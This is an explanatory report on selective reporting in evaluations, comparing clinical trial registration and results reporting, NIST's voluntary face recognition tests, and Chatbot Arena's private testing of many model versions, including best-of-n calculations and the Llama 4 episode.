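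Kaplan and Irvin also looked at the other outcomes in the 25 later trials. In 12 of them, the treatment had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers could have presented these benefits as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have looked positive, depending on whether the two real successes are among the 12. That is close to the earlier rate of 57%. Selective reporting could therefore account for the whole difference, although the calculation does not show that researchers before 2000 actually chose their outcomes in this way.

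The comparison also cannot prove that registration caused the decline. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, anything else that changed around 2000 could produce the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge this and consider several alternatives. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also became more involved in designing and running its trials. Researchers initiated most of the earlier ones themselves, while the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones. The most effective treatments may also have come first. Kaplan and Irvin doubt this because the FDA had already approved all of the later treatments, but an approved drug can still add little to the care that patients already receive.

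Neither tougher comparisons nor more demanding outcomes seem to explain the decline. The later trials used a placebo about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%). Many of the earlier successes concerned bodily measurements such as weight, blood pressure or artery width, while most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes. But sorting the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables by type of outcome shows that positive results also fell among those that counted deaths or illnesses, from seven of 14 earlier trials to one of 21 later ones.

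The 8% success rate in the NHLBI's 25 trials may not apply to large trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin's finding suggests that flexible reporting can produce many apparent successes, but the size of that effect remains uncertain.

### Late and missing results

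Many sponsors of clinical trials have not met their legal duty to report results. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) published what they believed was the first full assessment of compliance with the 2017 rule. They downloaded the entire registry in September 2019. About 7% of its 316,342 trials fell under the rule, and 4,209 of those had passed their deadline without permission for a delay. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 (40.9%) and late for another 964. They had submitted nothing for the remaining 1,523, more than a third. The share that met the deadline had not improved since July 2018.

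DeVito and colleagues found that industry sponsors had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had, after adjusting for other features of the trials. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest, so the sponsors that failed to report were not mainly large drug companies. US government bodies had the lowest rate, reporting 31.4% of their trials on time. These differences suggest that much of the failure comes from inexperience or a lack of staff rather than a wish to hide bad news. But once a trial was overdue, its results were more likely to stay missing if the sponsor was a company.

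DeVito and colleagues counted missing results but could not say what those results would have been. In the antidepressant study, the missing results could be identified because the FDA held the data. Only the registry makes it possible to calculate even a worst-case range for the share of the 4,209 trials that succeeded, and that range is 36 percentage points wide because the trials with missing results could all have failed or all have succeeded.

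The FDA has strong powers to close the gap but has rarely used them. It usually starts with a warning letter, called a pre-notice. If that fails, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem. After that, it can fine the sponsor up to $10,000 a day, according to FDA slides on the process. By April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties still listed eight formal notices in July 2026, and no fines.

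The few notices seem to have worked. UAEM (Universities Allied for Essential Medicines), a non-profit that campaigns for access to medicines, reported after the first five that they had been highly successful at getting sponsors to comply. The group petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and to impose fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the letters but would not commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement. DeVito and colleagues also think weak enforcement is the likely reason for poor compliance. That is plausible, though the FDA picked the few sponsors that received notices, so they may not show how others would respond.

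The FDA began to press harder on 30 March 2026, when it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not completed the registry's quality review. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting duty had no results in the registry. DeVito and colleagues' figure for 2019 was 36%, so compliance may have improved a little, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of trial. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies too often suppress unfavourable results. The history of antidepressants partly supports this, but the 29.6% does not measure how often companies do so, because it includes all missing results, favourable or not, and some of the trials had public funding.

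The messages asked for voluntary compliance. In November, Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency had sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. Two letters are still few compared with 3,000 trials. The letter to Duchesnay concerns a trial that had no results in the registry, which tested a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnant adolescents.

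Pkhakadze (2026) reported in *Key Finding* in late November that sponsors in Europe had also missed deadlines, posting only 48% of results within the legal period, and that the European Medicines Agency was introducing new enforcement measures.

### What registration leaves to the company

Registration makes it harder for companies to conceal that a trial took place or to choose its main outcome after seeing the data. But companies still decide which drugs to study, in which patients, at what dose and against what alternative. A company could register every trial and report every result on time, but still compare its drug only with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it is better than an older drug.

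The registry also contains no record of studies that nobody ran. If a company responded to the 2007 law by studying side effects less, as in Dranove and Jin's example, its registry record would still look perfect. This danger is limited because a company that runs no trials cannot get approval.

The FDA can order some of the missing studies, because it sometimes approves a drug on condition that the company does further research on safety or effectiveness afterwards. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many such studies were behind schedule or overdue. In July 2026 RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported more favourable research in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. Companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had such conditions when they were approved, and had published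 most of the results. Both findings can be true because a company can finish a study years late, but doctors go on prescribing the drug in the meantime.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug company cannot sell a drug without running trials. That requirement is why the FDA has a list of trials and why the antidepressant comparison is reliable. AI developers have mostly been free to release models without any external evaluation. A registry of AI evaluations would therefore list the tests that somebody chose to run and omit any model that was never tested. Finding those models would also require a list of the models themselves.

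It would be harder to say what each entry referred to. A drug keeps the same chemical composition from its trials to the pharmacy, and often for decades afterwards, but a developer can change a model every week by training it further, adjusting its safeguards or rewriting its standing instructions, all without changing its name. An entry would have to identify the exact version, and readers would need a way to know how much the version on sale differed from it. Deadlines would also have to be much shorter. Twelve months is a reasonable time to report on a drug that doctors will prescribe for 20 years, but a developer may replace a model more than once in that time.

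Fixing the question in advance would also offer less protection for AI evaluations than for drug trials. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of about 440 patients, and no company can run a trial of that size privately to preview the result, because patients, hospitals and ethics committees all know about it. An AI developer can first test a model in-house without outsiders knowing, then register only the external evaluations it expects to pass. Each entry would be accurate and dated before the external test.

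External testers could avoid part of this problem by registering evaluations themselves. Before each evaluation, an institute such as UK AISI could record the model version, the tasks and the standard for passing. It could release the record immediately, or after a set period if secrecy were necessary. Outsiders could then count the evaluations that never led to a published result and check whether the tester had changed the standard. But some developers might stop volunteering if they knew that a bad result could not stay hidden. Drug companies could not avoid compulsory registration by giving up trials, because they still needed them.

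## Face recognition: the US government test that vendors may enter or skip

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the US Commerce Department, runs a test of face recognition software that many companies enter voluntarily, even though they cannot hide a bad result. NIST says the test is meant to help government and police decide where and how to use the technology. For years NIST called it the Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a programme page that the agency keeps up to date, describes two current programmes, one for software that verifies identity and one for software that analyses faces in other ways, such as by estimating age.

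Entry is free and open to organizations worldwide, according to *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), but developers must pay their own engineers to fit the software to NIST's interface. They send NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own computers using government photographs that it does not share. NIST does not learn how the program works, and the program may not adapt to the photographs. It also may not contact any outside server, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). If NIST catches a program trying to do so, it stops all of that organization's tests and deletes its reports.

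In the main tracks (separate tests for separate tasks), a developer may submit one version every four months. Grother and colleagues write that the limit is meant to slow down developers who would tune their software to the test data, and to save computing time. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, developers cannot enter anonymously, and NIST publishes all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without a record of it only before NIST receives its software.

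Under these rules, developers still decide whether to enter and which version to send, but not whether the results are published. NIST makes one small exception for programs that are too slow. It does not post their results and asks for a faster version instead, though it reserves the right to report that the first version could not complete the test.

### False positives and false negatives

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

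Suppose a program scores ten pairs of photographs from 0 to 100. Five pairs show the same person and score 95, 90, 85, 70 and 55. The other five show different people and score 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10. A threshold of 50 accepts all five same-person pairs but also the different-person pair that scored 60, a false positive. Raising the threshold to 65 removes that error but rejects the same-person pair that scored 55, a false negative, and no other threshold avoids both errors.

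Most systems apply one threshold to everybody, which is how false match rates come to differ between groups. If a program gives pairs of different people in one group similarity scores ten points higher than in another, the highest-scoring pair gets 70 instead of 60. At a threshold of 65, the program then makes one false match in the first group and none in the second.

The consequences of an error depend on the task. In one-to-one matching, such as unlocking a phone, a false negative usually means trying again, while a false positive lets an impostor in. In one-to-many matching, the software searches a whole database for a face, and a false positive can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. Even at one false match per million comparisons, a search of 12 million photographs would produce about 12 wrong candidates, unless the software corrects for the database's size, as some programs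 do.

### The 2019 study of differences between groups

In December 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study of how error rates vary with sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs and pictures taken at border crossings.

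The largest differences between groups were in false positive rates, which often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men in one-to-one matching, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

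False negatives usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three, and the pattern depended on the photographs. In the mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had more false negatives than white and Black people. In the border pictures, which were of lower quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more. Some one-to-many algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives. Seven years later, the leading developers have changed but the disparities persist, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

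Grother and colleagues found differences in most of the algorithms, but they declined to average results across algorithms because a system normally uses only one and the average describes none of them. Craig Watson, who managed the research group, likewise told reporters, "don't try to generalize the results across all the technology."

Many people generalized anyway, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, objected. Its *The Critics Were Wrong* attributes the bad overall impression partly to NIST's open submissions, which let small research groups enter algorithms that have never been used outside the laboratory. The worst entrants had false negative rates as high as 99%. Among 17 of the most accurate one-to-one algorithms, the rate was at most 0.49% for Black women and 0.85% for white men.

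This is a fair warning against judging products by the average entrant. But ITIF also made a selection, because it looked only at the algorithms with the best overall accuracy. Even among these, its figures show some differences between demographic groups. When the threshold was set to give white men a false positive rate of 0.01%, more than half of the 17 algorithms had a rate of 0.03% or less for Black men, Asian men and white women. The rest therefore had more than three times the white male rate for at least one of those groups. ITIF also advises governments to use only the most accurate algorithms, but this is little help to someone whose local police have bought a different one.

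### Who stayed out

NIST has described its coverage of the industry only in general terms. In 2018, Grother and colleagues tested 127 one-to-many algorithms from 45 developers. They wrote that the entrants made up "a substantial majority of the face recognition industry" but only a tiny minority of academic groups, and that a number of other companies claiming to do face recognition had not taken part. NIST described the 99 developers in the 2019 study as a majority of the industry. Without a full list of developers, readers cannot tell whether the 2019 study missed one developer or nearly a hundred.

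A count of developers also gives a one-person firm the same weight as Amazon. Kaye's *This little-known facial-recognition accuracy test has big influence* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM did not enter the 2018 round. Microsoft entered and had some of the best results. A year later, Amazon was also missing from the demographic study, although it marketed face-matching software to US police. Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech* reports Watson saying that Amazon's cloud software did not work with NIST's procedures, and that NIST and Amazon were discussing how to test it in future.

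Amazon's explanation was that its technology could not be separated from its cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers send photographs to Amazon's computers, but NIST requires software in the test to run on NIST's computers without contacting a server, so Amazon could not have entered the service as it stood.

Amazon's service ran in the cloud, but that does not explain why Amazon could not build a version for the test. Microsoft also sold face recognition through its cloud, and it sent NIST a program that ran outside the cloud. Outsiders can also test a service while it runs in the cloud. Biometric Update, a trade publication, described how the consultancy Novetta had measured the accuracy of Amazon's service on relatively small databases. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted a law requiring every company in the business to let third parties test its software for accuracy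 and unfair bias. Microsoft had good scores and stood to gain from such a law, but that does not make Smith's argument wrong.

Amazon could have replied that a special version would not be the product its customers used. When outsiders audited its service without permission, it made a related complaint that their tests did not match the way the service was meant to work. It is reasonable to want a test to reflect the real product, but other vendors' entries may not do so either, since NIST does not require them to match what the vendors sell.

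The test results also gave a poor picture of what American agencies were buying. Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*, which draws on reporting by *Wired* in early 2019, found six Russian and Chinese companies at the top of the one-to-one test. US agencies were unlikely to use their software. When the State Department chose the French company Idemia to screen passport applications, it cited Idemia's accuracy compared with other suppliers that were not Russian or Chinese. IBM and Amazon sold to local police but had no results in the table.

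### Prototypes and products

Under the participation agreement, a submission need not be in use or on sale. Grother and colleagues describe the algorithms they tested in 2019 as prototypes, "not necessarily available as mature integrable products". They recommend that system owners use their own images to test the algorithm they run.

When the technology is improving quickly, installed products can perform much worse than new prototypes. In 2018, Grother and colleagues repeated a 2013 test in which the software searched 1.6 million mugshots. The best algorithm from 2013 failed to put the right person first in 4.1% of searches, compared with 0.23% for the best from June 2018. A police force still using the 2013 algorithm would have had about 18 times as many misses as the new results suggested. Grother and colleagues advised prospective users to find out whether installed software was older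 than the prototypes and to ask suppliers for the latest version.

Vendors can also choose which task to enter. Clearview AI, an American company that lets police search for a face among photographs collected from the internet, at first entered only the one-to-one test. It scored high, and its founder called the result an "unmistakable validation". *Who Has the Best Face Recognition*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that Clearview had not entered the one-to-many test, which is much closer to what its product does.

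A vendor that does badly can try again four months later. According to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1 Verification*, the one-to-one test had received 702 submissions from 255 providers by March 2023, or nearly three each. NIST's main results page lists only each developer's two newest versions, so a vendor can remove a poor result from that page in eight months by submitting two more. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that an older algorithm missing from the page may be better than the newer ones.

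Resubmission does less harm here than best-of-n selection, in which a developer tests many versions and reports only the highest score. NIST keeps old reports in a public archive, so anyone can look up earlier attempts. Luck also has little effect on scores because the sets of photographs are so large. If a program's true miss rate is 0.2%, chance would typically move its measured rate over 100,000 searches by only about 0.014 percentage points. A vendor whose score improves has probably either made better software or adapted it to the kind of photographs NIST uses. The four-month limit slows this adaptation but cannot rule it out.

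### IntelliVision's claims and its test record

Public test results can expose false advertising. IntelliVision sold face recognition software that manufacturers built into home security systems and smart home panels. From late 2018 to early 2024, its website advertised software with "zero gender or racial bias", according to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. The company also told trade customers that its software was among the most accurate on the market.

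IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The published results showed that their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. None of them was among the 100 best algorithms for false negatives in one-to-one matching in December 2023. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised, and had created variants of those images.

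The FTC announced the complaint and a proposed settlement in December 2024, and the commissioners unanimously approved the final order in January 2025. The order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company may make claims about accuracy or lack of bias only if competent and reliable testing supports them.

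Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the case but did not accept that software is biased whenever its error rates differ between groups. He considered the meaning of "bias" open to philosophical and political dispute. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, he held that the company had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

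The NIST results made IntelliVision's claim of top accuracy easy to check. If the company had never entered, the FTC would have had no public ranking to compare with the claim. But staying out would have protected IntelliVision only partly, because part of the complaint was that the company had no testing to support its claims. Any vendor that avoids all testing is open to the same charge, so one with weak software is safer making modest claims than staying out.

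### Why so many vendors enter

Vendors enter mainly because buyers ask for the scores. An executive at the American arm of NEC, a Japanese technology company, said in 2019 that federal agencies always checked with NIST before buying. The head of Ever AI, a smaller American vendor, said customers came steadily after its results were published, and customers in China and abroad asked the Chinese company Yitu about the test. A later guide by Biometric Update calls NIST evaluation "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and an explicit requirement for some.

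Most of the conditions for unravelling hold here, and a vendor without a score may lose a contract before it can explain why it has none.

Vendors can also use the test to learn how they rank. Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist who leads it, told Kaye that they generally have no idea how their algorithms compare with competitors'. A company can measure its own error rate, but it cannot run its rivals' unreleased software on NIST's photographs. It therefore knows less about where it will rank before entering than a developer that can preview an external test in full, which should weaken the selection effect.

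Buyers press developers harder to reduce some kinds of error than others. In 2019, Grother and colleagues wrote that developers in the test had a prime incentive to reduce false negatives overall. A police force notices when its software fails to find a suspect who is in the database. A false positive mainly harms the person wrongly matched, who did not choose the software. Since 2017, NIST had given developers data on demographic differences in the hope that they would reduce those differences. By 2019, it planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that pushed developers towards equal false positive rates across demographic groups.

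If a contract requires a NIST score but does not say which version of the software must have earned it, a vendor can submit its best prototype and deliver a different one. A large vendor can also skip the test if enough of its customers don't require a score.

### Entrants in 2025 and 2026

Participation remains high. The one-to-one test covered 390 algorithms in March 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Japan's tech giants, Facephi, Innovatrics climb NIST face biometrics ranks*. A year later it covered more than 350, and new companies were still joining. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes first entries from Iris ID, which placed 112th in its best category, and from the Vietnamese company FPT Telecom. In September 2026, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose to the top ranks of the one-to-many test,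 as Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*. Unknown companies have a strong reason to enter, because a high score can bring them to buyers' attention.

Amazon needs less introduction. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* still listed face comparison and face search in 2026. In the thread *AWS Rekognition NIST* on Amazon's support forum, a user asked whether NIST would test the service, because many contracts at the user's company required it. The only answer cited a federal security authorization based on a different NIST document. That authorization covers how well a cloud service protects data, not how accurately it recognizes faces.

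The large technology companies are also missing from NIST's newer test of software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Laws that require websites and shops to check customers' ages have created demand for such software. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) covered six algorithms in May 2024. By August 2025, its tables covered 33 algorithms from 20 developers, mostly specialists in biometrics and identity checks, and none from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Apple. More specialists have joined since, including Shufti in February 2026 (Biometric Update, *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*).

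Age estimation also shows that vendors can still choose which results to advertise after NIST has published them all. In August 2025, Cognitec (2025) announced that it had the best average ranking across both sexes and six world regions. In March 2026, ROC (2026) announced that it ranked first for children aged 13 to 16. Both could be right, since Hanaoka and colleagues found that no algorithm was best on every measure. With enough categories, many vendors can truthfully claim to be first in something, but buyers can check the rest of the table.

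NIST has begun to select entrants itself. Since October 2026, it has required new participants in the one-to-many test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching, as Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. This should keep out some of the weak prototypes that ITIF complained about.

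## Chatbot Arena: testing many versions and showing one

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI chatbots, lets developers test many versions at once and publishes scores only for the models they release. NIST, by contrast, accepts one version from each developer every four months and publishes every result. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators have since formed a company and now call both the company and the site Arena.

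### How votes become scores

A visitor to the site types a request and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor votes that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad, and only then learns the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that visitors therefore can't judge a model by its reputation.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from paired contests. Each model has a score R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

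$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A model that is 100 points ahead wins 64% of the time, and one that is 200 points ahead wins 76%. Arena's software calculates the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It can use shared opponents to compare two models that have never faced each other.

The leading models have similar scores. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. By the formula, that win rate implies a gap of about 56 points, or an average of three points per place. An error of ten points would hardly matter to someone choosing a chatbot, but it can move a model several places up the ranking.

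### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) audited the site. It covered about 2 million battles (single comparisons) and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models in the ranking. They began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

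Developers can test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under codenames. To identify the developers, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had built them. They attributed 27 models to Meta and ten to Google, and found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. None came from an academic laboratory. The counts are approximate because a model's answer about its origin can be wrong, and Meta's count may be unusually high because the period ended just before it released Llama 4. Arena disputed several of the paper's figures, but not the count of 27 Meta models.

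Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not tell how far the version Meta published was ahead of the others, or even whether it scored highest.

Battles also give developers the requests that real users type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This is partly because the site showed some companies' models much more often. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

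Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that open models had 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% in the paper. The figures differ mostly because the paper's counts only fully open-source models. The paper's current text gives 8.9% for those and 29.7% for other open-weight models, a total of 38.6%.

To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena battles. They compared each copy with a Meta model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, the two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it. Arena objected that an AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers,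 so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. The experiment suggests that a model can get better at Arena's kind of request without getting better in general, but it doesn't show how many points the model would gain in the ranking.

The audit also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. This affected about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model's score is based on old requests, but the requests users send change over time. For instance, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so the ranking may undervalue a retired model that was good at those languages. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through also changed the order of the other three.

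### The Llama 4 version that Meta did not release

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, Chatbot Arena ranked a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version to the site. According to the news site Skila AI, the customized version had ranked second and the downloadable one came 32nd.

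Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". As quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* (2026), LeCun said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results."

More votes would not have corrected the ranking, because visitors would still have been voting on the customized model. The size of the customized model's advantage became clear only when the operators tested the model Meta had released.

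### How much the best of several equal versions gains by luck

Reporting only the highest of n scores (best-of-n selection) inflates the result even if all n versions are equally good. Suppose that every version has the same true score, and that the measured score misses it by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Measured in units of σ, a single error is below z with probability Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution. All n errors are below z with probability Φ(z)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, whose average is

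$$e_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where φ is the normal density. The best of n equal versions will on average score $e_n\sigma$ too high. For ten versions, $e_n$ is 1.54, so with a σ of 15 points the winner looks about 23 points better than it is.

| Versions tested | Expected error of the best score | If σ is 15 points | If σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
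| 2 | 0.56σ | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 13 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 23 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 30 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 34 | 11 |

The error depends more on the number of votes than on the number of versions. Going from ten versions to 50 increases the error by less than half, while the number of votes determines σ. If a model gets v votes against opponents of equal strength, its measured win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√v. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven points of score, so σ is roughly 347/√v, or 15 points after about 540 votes and six after 3,000. Ties make the true figure somewhat smaller.

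### The operators' reply

Arena's first defence was that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases, so developers can't report just their highest score from testing. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by this answer because it doesn't address the main complaint. A developer that sees all the private scores can release the version that scored highest, and Arena then publishes that score.

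The second defence is stronger. Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and luck in the earlier votes should not carry over to the new ones. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the error grows very slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as votes accumulate. In a simulation based on real Arena data, the gain from luck was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

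Arena's operators also objected to the paper's simulation, which originally showed a gain of 100 points or more. They wrote that this number depended entirely on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. The paper's main text now gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, though a summary box still gives about 100 points for ten.

Arena is right about the size of the luck. The rough formula above gives 14 points for 50 versions and 3,000 votes, without allowing for ties. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) made a separate estimate by resampling 4,676 Arena battles. With 27 versions, the expected gain was 45 points when models had a median of 163 votes each, but only 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median at launch.

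Ten points can still move a model up about three places near the top, and the gain can be larger on specialised leaderboards, which have fewer votes. Hays and colleagues simulated a related tactic, in which a developer openly lists several identical copies of a model and benefits from whichever ranks highest. With one extra copy, some models rose by seven places or more. The gains were larger on leaderboards such as coding, where each pair of models had been compared 30 times or fewer.

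How quickly new votes remove the error depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from private testing. If it does, an 11-point error after 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 points after another 3,000, and to about one point once the total reaches 30,000. If Arena discards the private votes and starts again at release, the error disappears at once, as Hays and colleagues note. In early 2025 Arena kept them and counted them toward the 2,000 votes a new model needed to be listed. A developer could therefore announce a lucky rank on launch day, before new votes had corrected it.

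Arena also denied favouritism. It wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This answers the claim that the policy was secret, but a policy open to every developer still favours companies that can afford to build 27 versions.

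### Luck and taste

The calculation so far assumes all versions are equally good, but in practice they differ. *Feedback on Figure 7* criticizes the paper's simulation for mixing real differences between versions with luck, and says that helping developers choose the best version is "part of a benchmark's job".

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap, but the copies still ranked differently, and a developer could have kept the higher one. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. If the published margins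 are the usual 95% ones, this gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it was probably not all luck.

Suppose that a developer's ten versions have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the voting error has a standard deviation of 15. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20^2+15^2}=25$$

The highest-scoring of the ten versions will on average score 1.54 × 25, or about 38 points, above the developer's average version. Real differences account for 20²/25², or 64%, of the variance, so about 25 of the 38 points are real and 14 are luck (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). New votes will remove the 14 points but not the other 25, because visitors to the site do prefer that version.

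Whether those 25 points are a problem depends on what people take the score to mean. If they take it to mean how much Arena's visitors like a model, there is no problem, because the developer released the version those visitors liked best and its customers get that same version. But many people read the ranking as a measure of general ability, and versions of one model can differ mainly in tone, length and layout. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, concluding that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical requests. According to its *FAQ*, Arena adjusts its scores for style, but an adjustment can remove only the effects of the features it measures.

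Choosing the version voters like best also makes comparisons between companies misleading. If one company picks the best of 27 versions and another submits its only one, the ranking compares an exceptional version with a typical one. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one in this way.

The customized Llama 4 model is the best evidence that appealing to voters' tastes can affect a model's Arena ranking more than luck. Meta had tuned it to please people, and it ranked 30 places above the version Meta released. With a few thousand votes, luck is worth roughly ten points, far too little to explain that gap.

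### The rules in 2026

Arena still lets developers test several unreleased versions at once, and its rules limit the number only to what the system can handle. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each version gets its own anonymous label and normally collects at least 1,000 votes. Arena then shares the result privately with the developer and removes the model from the site, though the developer can withdraw it earlier. A test of a public model cannot be stopped once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model, and the rest must be between two public models.

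The main change is that the version a developer releases now carries a "preliminary" tag if it was first tested anonymously. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this has applied since 18 September 2025, and the tag stays until the model has enough new votes. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had promised the tag only for models whose developers had tested more than ten at the same time, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The rule now covers every privately tested model, but it no longer specifies a number of votes, and it does not specify whether the private votes are ever removed from the score. Arena can exclude old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from that month.

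Other rules would make it harder to repeat the Llama 4 episode. A developer that wants a model ranked before its public release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles.

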